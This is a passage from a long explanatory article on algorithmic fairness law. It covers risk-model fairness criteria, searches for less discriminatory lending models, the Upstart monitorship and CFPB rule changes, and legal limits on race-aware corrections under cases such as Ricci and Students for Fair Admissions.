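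The reasoning is sound, and the label-bias example above shows how its conclusion could be true. But no one observes how many crimes people really commit, so the article cannot show that the adjustment was the right size. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that the adjustment could correct too much or too little.

Their follow-up figures give reason to suspect that the adjustment corrected far too much. They checked the adjusted model against later arrests for 621 Black people and 623 others. The model put 607 of the Black people and 614 of the others in the same category. The article uses "positive" to mean high risk in one place and low risk in another, but the figures fit known arrest rates only if this category is low risk. The model therefore achieved parity by rating almost everyone low risk.

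Of the 441 people in this sample who had a new arrest, the original model rated 231 low risk and the adjusted model rated 421 low risk. Some of the additional 190 may have been innocent or arrested for something trivial, but almost all of them would have to be for the adjustment to work without reducing public safety. Releasing nearly everyone might still be a defensible policy, but a county would not need a risk assessment tool to carry it out.

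Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also tried equalized odds, with less drastic results. Accuracy fell from 74% to 69% for Black people and rose slightly for others. But the error rates, measured by later arrests, were still far from equal. The adjusted model rated 51% of the Black people who were rearrested as low-risk, compared with 72% of the others who were rearrested.

The article finds a similar pattern in an earlier study of mortgage applications from 2019, in which a fairness adjustment cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points but raised the false positive rate by 362%. Those data recorded whether lenders had approved each application, not whether borrowers repaid, so a "false positive" was an applicant whom a lender had refused but who might have repaid in full. The case against taking measured accuracy at face value is therefore stronger here.

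### Whether any law requires these criteria

None of the laws discussed so far requires a model to satisfy any of the three formulas, though some come close to requiring calibration. In *Ewert*, the Canadian prison service's duty of accuracy required it to study whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Under the Uniform Guidelines, US employers whose test has an adverse impact should investigate, where feasible, whether a group's lower scores correspond to lower job performance.

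Credit law requires less than calibration within each group. A credit-scoring system that meets ECOA's test for using age can still overestimate women's risk. The defence in HUD's 2020 rule, which was blocked, resembled predictive parity, but it applied to approved borrowers.

Equalized odds has even less support in law. The first step of a disparate-impact claim usually compares how often a rule excludes each group, including applicants who would have defaulted. A borrower could offer a gap in false positive rates as further evidence of harm, but she would struggle to measure it without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. A defendant who challenges a risk assessment tool under the Constitution would still have to prove a discriminatory purpose even after showing a gap in error rates, just as the defendant in *McCleskey* had to despite his sentencing figures.

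The law also tends to compare people on the facts available at the time of the decision. California's Racial Justice Act, for example, compares defendants who have committed similar offences. Equalized odds instead groups people by what they do later, which a judge cannot know. Two defendants with identical records would be legally comparable, but equalized odds places them in different groups if only one later reoffends.

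### Hellman's argument about error ratios

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman makes the best-known legal case for looking at errors. She argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness concerns how the judge treats him. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which can show how a decision-maker balances the two errors.

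In ProPublica's data, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Among white defendants, it produced 349 and 461, a ratio of about 0.8 to 1. If judges had detained everyone with a medium or high score, Broward County would have accepted twice as many needless detentions per mistaken release for Black defendants as for white defendants. That looks like giving less weight to Black defendants' liberty. Hellman claims only that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness, not that they are unfair in themselves. US law similarly treats unequal effects as grounds for further inquiry.

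The two-group example shows how weak that suspicion can be. In group A, the lender makes 120 false positives and 80 false negatives, a ratio of 1.5. In group B, it makes 300 and 50, a ratio of 6. Yet it weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way in both groups, since it refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. The ratios differ because more of group B's applicants are in the high band. To find out whether a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, an investigator would learn more by comparing the riskiest applicants it approves from each group.

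The ratio of false positives to false negatives can also be equal in two groups whose error rates are very different. A tool that makes 30 false positives and 20 false negatives per 1,000 people in one group, and 300 and 200 in another, has a ratio of 1.5 in both, but it errs ten times as often in the second.

Hellman's distinction between belief and treatment is also less clear-cut than it seems. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means a higher risk in one group than in another, its users have an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. A judge who knew that a score of 7 overstated women's risk, for example, would have good reason to take a defendant's sex into account.

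Still, false positives matter in law, especially when a decision-maker has to justify a rule. In *Griggs*, employees without diplomas had done good work, which showed that Duke Power's new requirements would keep capable people out of the better jobs. The Court counted that against the company without asking whether the requirements wrongly excluded capable Black workers more often than capable white ones.

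## Business justification and the search for less discriminatory models

A lender whose model refuses one group more often can still defeat a disparate-impact claim by justifying the model, unless another model would serve the same purpose with less harm. Researchers usually translate these last two steps of the claim into a single condition, that the model predicts accurately and no equally accurate model has a smaller gap in refusal rates. Whether this condition is a good translation depends partly on what the lender is entitled to predict.

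### Default risk or profit

A model that predicts default well will usually count as justified. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, say this is widely accepted, although lawyers disagree about which other ways of making money count as justifications. Coots and colleagues go further, saying creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as a reason for disparities in lending.

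A lender can profit from things other than low risk. Suppose two borrowers each have a 10% risk of default, but one compares offers from five lenders and the other accepts the first. A model trained to maximise profit would charge the second borrower more. If members of one group tend to compare fewer offers, they will pay more for the same risk, however accurate the model is.

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace used this distinction in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) to study the prices of mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. The companies take on the credit risk and charge lenders for it using a grid based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders pay the same charge for two borrowers in the same cell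 of the grid, so a racial gap in those borrowers' interest rates must have a cause other than credit risk.

In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 0.036 points more on refinancing. The difference on home-purchase loans comes to about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. The estimated total cost to minority borrowers was $765 million a year in that version and more than $450 million in the published version.

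But interest rates are only part of a mortgage's price. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo (2021) also had data on discount points, which are upfront payments that buy a lower rate, in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* In their sample of federally insured loans, minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. This casts doubt on the size of the gap that Bartlett and his colleagues found, but not on the idea of separating risk from other sources of profit.

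The economist Gary Becker proposed the test that Coots and colleagues used when they compared returns on men's and women's loans. They also compared returns by race and found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups. A stricter standard for Black borrowers would have made their loans more profitable than those to other groups.

Regulators have sometimes rejected extra revenue as a justification. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites the CFPB's cases against the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let dealers add to a borrower's interest rate. The CFPB found no legitimate business need for the practice and suggested three alternatives, all of which would have reduced the lenders' revenue. No court ruled on the point, because both companies settled.

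Profit can't be irrelevant, though, because the 20% break-even point in the two-group example depends on what a lender earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. A sensible rule would let lenders count the cost of defaults, but not the extra money they can get from borrowers who will accept a worse price.

### Equal accuracy, different gaps

Suppose a lender has ten applicants, five men and five women, and three of each would repay. One model refuses two of the women who would repay and makes no other mistakes, so it approves three men and one woman. Another refuses one man and one woman who would repay, and approves two of each. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants, but only the second satisfies statistical parity.

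Researchers call this model multiplicity, meaning that many models predict about equally well but make their mistakes on different people. Black and colleagues argue that a model with a disparity therefore almost always has an equally accurate, less discriminatory alternative. They concede that the improvement may be small, especially if the original model makes few errors. Switching models can also move harm from one person to another. In the ten-person example, switching to the second model gives one more woman a loan but takes one away from a man who would have repaid it.

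New information can reduce the number of mistakes as well as redistribute them. Suppose the lender in the two-group example starts collecting applicants' rent payment records. The records divide each group's high-risk band into two halves, one in which 10% would default and one in which 70% would. The lender now approves the safer half as well as everyone in the low-risk band.

| Result | Original model | With rent records |
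|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 80% | 90% |
| Group B approved | 50% | 75% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Defaults among approved loans | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions among 2,000 applicants | 1,450 | 1,730 |
| Profit, if a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $4 | $650 | $825 |

The new model is better for the lender and for both groups. If a repaid loan earned $1,000 and a default cost $4,000, the lender would gain $175,000. It could therefore spend up to $87.50 per applicant collecting rent records without losing money. Black and colleagues would require lenders to make any such investment that pays for itself.

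The original model was calibrated, and the lender applied the same threshold to everyone. Calibration can therefore help justify a model, but it can't rule out a less discriminatory alternative.

### Methods of searching

The oldest method is to drop one input at a time, retrain the model, and see whether the gap shrinks. It fails when two inputs carry the same information, as the applicant's district and school did in the earlier example. Dropping inputs in pairs would catch that case, but 300 inputs form 44,850 pairs, and larger combinations soon become too many to test one by one.

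A developer can train many versions of a model with different settings or samples of the data, and keep the one with the smallest disparity between groups among those that predict well enough. The developer can also penalise the model during training for disparity as well as for errors. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output, and the first is trained to make that prediction harder. These methods can search widely, but their failure to find a less discriminatory model doesn't prove that none exists.

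Gillis and colleagues designed a method that can sometimes provide that proof. They start from a lender's profit. If every loan earns R when repaid and loses L in a default, and p is the base rate of default, the expected profit per applicant is

R(1 − p)(1 − FPR) − L × p × FNR,

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. A replacement model that does no worse on either rate cannot reduce profit in this simple setting. The search therefore looks for the model f with the smallest disparity Δ(f) such that

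FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ and FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀,

where FPR₀ and FNR₀ are the original model's rates. A lender willing to give up some accuracy can add a small allowance to either limit.

The method is called mixed-integer programming because it combines ordinary numbers, the weights on the inputs, with a yes-or-no variable for each applicant that records whether the model makes a mistake. The software rules out whole sets of possible models until it finds the best one or runs out of time. It also reports the lowest disparity that could still be possible. If this is close to the original model's disparity, the lender has evidence that it could not have reduced the disparity much, at least with a linear model and the same data.

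Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found a less discriminatory model in every one. One audit compared people with short credit files to people with longer ones. The gap in wrongful refusals between the two groups narrowed from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points, and both error rates fell slightly.

Those results come from the data used for the search, but the improvement held up on separate test data in 15 of the 18 audits. Some of the results look suspiciously good. In one audit of about 200 loans from the German Credit dataset, the original model refused 36% of good borrowers and the replacement refused none, which suggests the search had fitted the replacement to those particular loans. None of the audits compared racial groups.

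### When an alternative only looks better

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show how badly results on past data can mislead a court. Suppose a claimant has the lender's training data and a list of everyone who applied after the model went into use. She proposes a rule that approves only those in the training data who repaid, plus every later applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the training data and has no disparity among the later applicants, but no lender could use it.

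A court would reject that rule, but no clear line separates it from a complex model that has memorised much of its data. Developers normally guard against memorisation by testing a model on records they have kept aside, but by the time of a trial both sides may have seen all the records. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future and have a significantly smaller disparity. The court would then have to weigh evidence, including how complex the new model is, rather than rely on a calculation alone.

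A lender may choose between two models that look equally good during development, then learn from later applicants that the rejected model would have had a smaller gap. That is a good reason to switch models, but weak evidence that the lender did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues would judge liability using only the data available before the model went into use.

They have less sympathy for lenders who say that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. A perfectly accurate model would have a gap in approval rates if base rates differed. In the two-group example, it would approve the 84% of group A and the 75% of group B who would repay, and earn $1,590 at $1 per repaid loan. Equalising the approval rates at 75% would mean refusing 90 good borrowers from group A, which would reduce the profit to $1,500. The lender's actual models earn only $650 and $825, far less than the $1,500 that is possible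 with equal approval rates. This trade-off is unavoidable only for nearly perfect models, so it is a poor defence for an ordinary one, though nobody may be able to find a better model.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. But they also show that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to that model as it liked. The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model is therefore a weak excuse for not looking for a less discriminatory one.

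In their experiments, a simple search sometimes found a less discriminatory model. They trained 10,000 slightly different versions of each model, drew 100 at random, and chose the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data before testing it on another. On Adult, a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Random forests also became slightly more accurate, while logistic regression became less accurate. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, the search made no significant improvement.

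The chosen model was often not the best of the 100 on the test data. For random forests on Adult, it was the best only 30% to 37% of the time. A firm that searches honestly will therefore reject some models that later turn out to have smaller gaps. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this, whereas Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model might be evidence that a firm knew of a better option. Both positions are reasonable if courts look at what the firm's tests showed when it chose its model.

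### A legal duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that a firm should have to make a reasonable search for an alternative before using a model with unequal effects, instead of waiting for a claimant to find one. Their legal argument is that a lender can hardly call its model "necessary" if it could have found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups through reasonable effort.

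Older cases support requiring employers to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer pleading business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose as well with less racial impact. It added that avoiding some extra administrative cost did not justify keeping a discriminatory practice. In 1975 the Supreme Court described alternatives as something the worker could prove, and this later became the usual rule. But the 1978 Uniform Guidelines still expected employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test.

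The argument fits HUD's regulation, which uses that word, better than the old Regulation B. The old Regulation B required only a legitimate business need, which several models could meet. The practical case for a duty to search is stronger. A rejected applicant has neither the lender's data nor its software, while the lender's developers already train and compare many models to find the most accurate. Recording each model's disparity too would take little extra work.

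Under the proposal, a firm would need ways to obtain or estimate demographic data, measure disparities, search for alternatives, and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. The hope was that the CFPB, the EEOC and HUD would adopt the duty, but since 2025 all three have moved to withdraw their rules or guidance on disparate impact.

### What lenders do

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test their models. Lenders covered by fair-lending law had dedicated teams and formal testing procedures, but they differed widely in how hard they searched for less discriminatory models. Most interviewees said their main method was to drop one input at a time. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1% or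 2% of the best performance.

Lenders also measured performance in different ways. Some used accuracy or forecast dollar losses. Others used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Another common measure, KS, is the largest distance between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and borrowers who repay.

Many firms would accept almost no loss in model performance, whichever measure they used. One specialist recalled modellers who rejected an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the existing model scored 0.50. Another had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Yet the same firms might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before rebuilding it. A lender that tolerates such a decline for its own convenience will struggle to justify rejecting a less discriminatory model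 over a smaller loss.

Some firms hardly searched at all. One lawyer's bank saw little value in testing models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them. Another institution considered a model low risk if its predicted default rate for each racial group matched that group's past rate. The lender in the two-group example could have passed that test with its original model and never looked at rent records.

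Many lenders also separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias. Only the testers see data on race, because lenders worry that modellers who had it might commit disparate treatment. One engineer described being told to change a model but not being allowed to see the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another institution gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it so that they couldn't infer the demographic data from repeated results.

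Executives made the final decision and could keep the original model if they accepted the legal risk. The prospect of a federal examination most often persuaded them to act. In an examination, officials inspect a lender's records and procedures whether or not anyone has complained. One lawyer said the firm searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of being sued.

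These accounts are self-reported, and the study included no small lenders or state regulators. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

### The Upstart dispute

Lenders rarely publish the details of their searches for less discriminatory models. The main exception is Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning and information about applicants' education. In December 2020 it agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model, after the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns about discrimination.

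The monitor's last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), found that no individual input seemed likely to be a proxy for race or sex, but that Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. By trying different settings and combinations of inputs, the monitor found an alternative model that would probably have reduced the gap with acceptable trade-offs. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor did not recommend adopting the alternative.

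Upstart accepted most of the monitor's recommendations, including a search whenever a group's adverse impact ratio fell significantly below 0.90. Under that rule, even the model with rent records in the two-group example, whose ratio is 0.83, would lead to another search. But Upstart did not accept the monitor's test of whether an alternative model performed well enough.

Suppose Upstart's current model has a measured error of 5.0%, with an uncertainty range of 4.7% to 5.3%, and an alternative has an error of 5.2%. The monitor would accept the alternative because its error falls within the current model's range, which the monitor called the Uncertainty Interval. Upstart would instead compare the two models directly, and might reject the alternative after finding that its error was between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points higher.

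Both calculations can be correct. If an unusual number of borrowers default, both models will probably look worse, so comparing them on the same borrowers removes much of the uncertainty. Upstart's method is therefore better at detecting whether a difference exists. The monitor wanted to know whether the difference would matter in practice, but its interval is an odd way to measure that, because a lender with less data will, other things being equal, have a wider interval and have to accept worse alternatives. A limit in dollars, or the decline that a lender already tolerates between updates, would be a more direct test.

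Relman Colfax has a stronger case when it warns that lenders could rarely adopt less discriminatory models if those models had to perform exactly as well as the original. Developers choose the original model because it does best on a particular measure, so alternatives often do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax commonly saw such losses in its work as monitor, so the equal accuracy promised in the academic work looks optimistic.

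The dispute also involves the difference between risk and profit. Upstart's measure of performance included both default and early repayment, which deprives investors of interest. When the monitor looked only at default, the alternative was essentially indistinguishable from the original. Upstart therefore had little reason to reject the alternative if creditworthiness is the only legitimate aim, but its position is stronger if a lender may also consider how long a borrower will keep paying interest. Upstart argued that it depended on outside investors who cared about small differences in accuracy, and Relman Colfax accepted that a court might agree.

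### Examinations since January 2025

In January 2025, the CFPB reported on its examinations of credit card lenders in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights*. Its examiners found that some lenders' scoring models produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used freely available debiasing software to build alternative models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting about as well as the originals. The CFPB told the lenders to look for such alternatives themselves.

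That pressure has largely gone. According to Black and colleagues, the CFPB later said in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence, which effectively ended its reviews for disparate impact. The 2026 rule then removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Claims over mortgages and under state law remain possible, but if examinations were the main reason lenders looked for less discriminatory models, occasional lawsuits are unlikely to have the same effect.

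### Near-equivalent models in Catalan prisons

US sentencing law has no comparable step at which a defendant can win by proposing a better risk assessment tool. Researchers can still look for a better tool, as Singh and Castillo did for RisCanvi, which is used in Catalan prisons. They built simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points, and required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. They then searched for models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy that had smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

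The search produced 78 models. Many weighted the same facts quite differently, yet two models chosen at random made the same prediction about a given person 91% of the time. For nearly 70% of the 1,881 releases in the 2019 test data, all 78 models made the same prediction. For the other 30% or so, mostly people close to the threshold, the prediction depended on which model the authorities chose, so a prisoner could lose a chance of parole because of a choice that the evidence did not require.

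Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. They compare this to the principle that courts should resolve doubt in the defendant's favour, and note that their method automatically gives prisoners what they might otherwise have to win on appeal. The number of models is therefore a policy choice, because adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it.

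| Result on 2019 releases | RisCanvi | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 15.0 points | 5.9 points |

Under the usual translation, the new policy is a less discriminatory alternative to RisCanvi because it is about as accurate and has much smaller gaps. But it would wrongly flag about 370 people who stayed out of prison, compared with about 70 under RisCanvi, while missing about 290 fewer of those who came back. It would therefore fail the stricter test that Gillis and colleagues use for lenders, which allows neither error rate to rise. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a needless detention matters compared with a new crime, and overall accuracy gives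 the two equal weight.

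## When correcting a model uses a protected attribute

A lender that wants to narrow a gap between groups usually has to know or estimate each applicant's group. If it acts on that knowledge, an applicant who loses a loan may claim unequal treatment because of race or sex. The same correction can therefore protect the lender from a disparate-impact claim and expose it to a disparate-treatment claim. The lender's risk depends mostly on where in its work it uses group membership.

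### From testing to training

The risk is lowest when a lender uses group membership only for testing. Developers build the model without it, and someone else measures the gap between groups afterwards. If the gap is large, the lender might drop an input or start collecting rent records, and then judge every applicant on the same facts. Federal law encourages some of this testing through Regulation B, which makes the results of certain self-tests privileged, so neither applicants nor agencies can use them to prove a violation. The CFPB kept that protection in 2026.

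A lender can go further and use group data to choose among finished models. Several engineers told Black and colleagues that their firms were comfortable with this, and one said the lawyers "were happy with that level of arm's length".

A developer can use race to choose among models even when none of them takes race as an input. The developer in an earlier example, who builds twenty such models and picks the one that refuses the most Black applicants, is discriminating on purpose. A lender that picks the one that refuses the fewest has also chosen a model for its racial effect, and lawyers disagree about whether the law should treat the two choices alike.

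Group membership can also enter during training. A common method is to look for the model f that minimises

L(f) + λ × Δ(f),

where L(f) measures prediction errors, Δ(f) is the gap between groups in the training data, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. The finished model takes only permitted inputs, but it may narrow the gap by rewarding proxies. Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova (2018) gave an example in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* An employer's records include work experience and hair length. When the developer requires similar hiring rates for men and women, the model starts giving credit for long hair, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women.

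Developers can also use race in training for the opposite purpose, to keep other inputs from standing in for it. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed such a method in 2011. In the earlier example, living in a certain district added 3 percentage points to anyone's risk of default and being Black added 5, but a blind model added about 4.6 points to the score of every resident of the district. A model trained with race as an input would learn the two effects separately. The developer would then score everyone as if they had the average value for race. Since 20% of applicants are Black, this adds the same 1 point to every score, and living in the district adds only 3. Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie defend a similar method for pretrial risk assessment in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020).

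Most lenders avoid both training methods. Many think Regulation B's ban on considering race applies to building a model, so they keep data on race from their modellers. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading. One engineer they interviewed had used adversarial debiasing and found it far more effective than dropping inputs one at a time.

### Separate thresholds for two groups

The most direct correction is to use a different decision threshold for each group. The lender in the two-group example approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.625. To raise the ratio to 0.8 without changing anything for group A, it must approve 64% of group B, or 640 people. That means accepting 140 of B's high-band applicants, of whom 56 would be expected to default. The lender would still refuse all 200 of A's high-band applicants, although their risk is the same.

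The lender could reach the same ratio in other ways. The table uses the earlier assumption that a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $4.

| Policy | Change in loans | Change in expected defaults | Profit | Same rule for both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | None | $650 | Yes |
| Approve 140 of B's high-band applicants | 140 more | 56 more | $510 | No |
| Refuse 175 of A's low-band applicants | 175 fewer | About 18 fewer | $562.50 | No |
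| Approve a random 41% of everyone in the high band | 288 more | About 115 more | $362 | Yes |

The third row shows a danger in treating the ratio as a target. Turning away 175 safe applicants from group A costs the lender less than approving anyone else from group B, so a rule based only on the ratio would reward the lender even though no applicant benefits. The last policy treats everyone in a band alike but costs the most. Using rent records worked better than any of these policies, raising the ratio to 0.83 and profit to $825, but a lender can't count on finding such useful data.

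Corbett-Davies and Goel, who generally favour a single threshold, acknowledge that separate lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. That is a serious argument for a legislature, but it gives a lender no defence under ECOA, because an applicant could show that belonging to another group would have changed the result.

US employment law forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress enacted this ban in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, in response to the US Employment Service's practice in the 1980s of reporting job seekers' test scores as percentiles within their own racial group.

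### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The Supreme Court considered a less direct correction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white. Fearing a disparate-impact claim, the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exams then sued the city.

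The Court ruled for the plaintiffs, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which an employer can justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The racial gap in passing rates did not meet that standard by itself. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and the Court found strong evidence of neither.

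The Court added that an employer may consider race when it designs a test, before anyone takes it, to give everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, a firm that compares models before using one is in a safer position than one that changes people's results after seeing them. A firm that replaces a model already in use falls somewhere between, though future applicants have no results yet that it could take away.

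*Ricci* interprets Title VII, so it binds public and private employers but not lenders. A court could still apply its test to credit, as courts have done with other rules from employment law. Under that test, if ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims, as the CFPB now maintains, a car lender could not defend a race-conscious correction by citing fear of such a claim under ECOA. It would have to point to state law. A mortgage lender could still cite the Fair Housing Act.

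### *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court reviewed admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that counted race in some applicants' favour. The Court found that the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, were too vague for judges to measure. It also objected that the programmes relied on racial stereotypes, had no logical end point and, because places were limited, disadvantaged the applicants they did not favour.

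Some of these objections apply less to lending. A lender can count the extra loans it makes, and approving 140 more people from group B does not take a loan from anyone in group A. But the Court also condemned racial balancing, and choosing a threshold to produce a set ratio looks very much like racial balancing.

The decision binds governments through the Constitution and recipients of federal money through Title VI. It does not directly bind private lenders, but it may influence how judges read the laws that do. Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Title VII uses much the same language as Title VI.

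Section 1981, the 1866 law on contracts, also applies to private firms. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, had probably violated it by offering $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. A loan is also a contract, so a private lender that openly reserves loans for one race could face the same claim.

### Whether race-aware design is disparate treatment

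Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many corrections are not disparate treatment. Developers make many choices about data, outcomes and methods, and different choices produce different models. No applicant has a right to the model that came first. If a lender notices that its model is unfair to Black applicants and builds a fairer one, it has considered race, but it judges each applicant by the same race-neutral rule.

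Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that an algorithm may sometimes use race to decide which other facts to rely on. For instance, frequent changes of address might predict default among white borrowers but not among Black borrowers. A model that used race could then ignore address changes for Black borrowers. That would make it more accurate, but two people with the same record could receive different scores because of their race. Her position is therefore much harder than Kim's to reconcile with Regulation B.

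Jason Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, is less willing to separate a model's design from its treatment of applicants. Adding a racial constraint during training changes the decisions some applicants get, so Bent regards it as race-conscious action that needs a legal justification. He thought affirmative action law could provide one. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang (2020) were more pessimistic in *Affirmative Algorithms*. They warned that courts would probably treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, and looked for support in government-contracting cases that allowed a public body to use race to remedy discrimination for which it was responsible. *Students for Fair Admissions* has since made the justification Bent proposed harder to establish, at least for governments.

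The twenty blind models pose a problem for both Kim and Bent. If Kim's argument is that a blind model treats nobody according to race, it would seem to excuse a developer who picks the model that refuses the most Black applicants. She also needs to distinguish choosing a model to exclude a group from choosing one to remove an unjustified barrier. The law already makes a similar distinction, since disparate-impact doctrine directs firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives, which requires comparing models' effects. But Bent's reasoning, taken to its limit, would make any lender that followed that direction liable for disparate treatment.

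Recent rulings on school admissions mostly support Kim. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld an admissions policy that a selective public high school in Virginia had adopted partly to increase diversity. The policy reserved places for the best students at each middle school, and evaluators did not know applicants' race. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73% to 54%. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Kennedy had likewise written in *Inclusive Communities* that "mere awareness of race" does not by itself make a housing policy unlawful.

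These rulings give more protection to a lender that chooses among race-blind models than to one that trains a model to meet a racial target. The CFPB's 2026 interpretation of Regulation B increases the difference, because its ban on deliberate proxies also covers proxies meant to help a group. The ban could cover a model that has learned to reward the district because many Black applicants live there. Pope and Sydnor's method instead reduces the influence of proxies, but it has the weakness of still requiring the developer to put race into the training data.

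### Special purpose credit programmes

ECOA long gave lenders a lawful way to treat applicants differently by race or sex, through its exception for special purpose credit programmes. The exception covers programmes authorised by law, those run by nonprofits, and those that for-profit lenders offer to meet "special social needs" under the regulator's standards. Before July 2026, a bank could write a plan for a group that would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms under the bank's usual standards, and could require participants to share a race, national origin or sex. The lender in the two-group example could perhaps have offered its 140 extra loans this way.

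The CFPB's 2026 rule forbids for-profit lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special-purpose credit programme. They may use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but they need evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Consumer groups objected that a lender would have to admit it would otherwise break the law. The CFPB replied that a lender seeking an exception to ECOA's central ban should have to explain why it needs one. NCLC expects the conditions to end for-profit programmes in practice.

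The CFPB relies on a 1976 congressional report that refers to consumers who "would effectively be denied credit" without such programmes. The bureau finds no evidence that any credit market still shuts people out because of race or sex, and says that fifty years of anti-discrimination law have changed lending. Opponents point to continuing gaps, such as the 30-point difference between Black and white homeownership rates in 2022 that Rouzer cites. Such a gap doesn't show that lenders refuse people because of race, but the old rule didn't require proof of that, and it also covered people who could get credit only on worse terms.

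The CFPB's use of the 1976 report is also open to criticism because, as one industry commenter noted, the agency gave little weight to congressional reports when they supported disparate impact. The CFPB has a better argument from the statute, which expressly lets it set standards that for-profit programmes must meet. Its opponents answer that this power does not let it abolish what Congress allowed.

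The CFPB also cited *Students for Fair Admissions*, though it did not decide whether the statutory exception is unconstitutional. Consumer groups replied that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does not bind private lenders. Oddly, as Consumer Finance Monitor notes, the law on programmes offered by governments and nonprofits has not changed, even though government programmes that lend by race are the most exposed to strict scrutiny. In 2024, for example, a federal court in Texas ruled against a federal agency that presumed members of certain racial groups to be disadvantaged when deciding which businesses to help.

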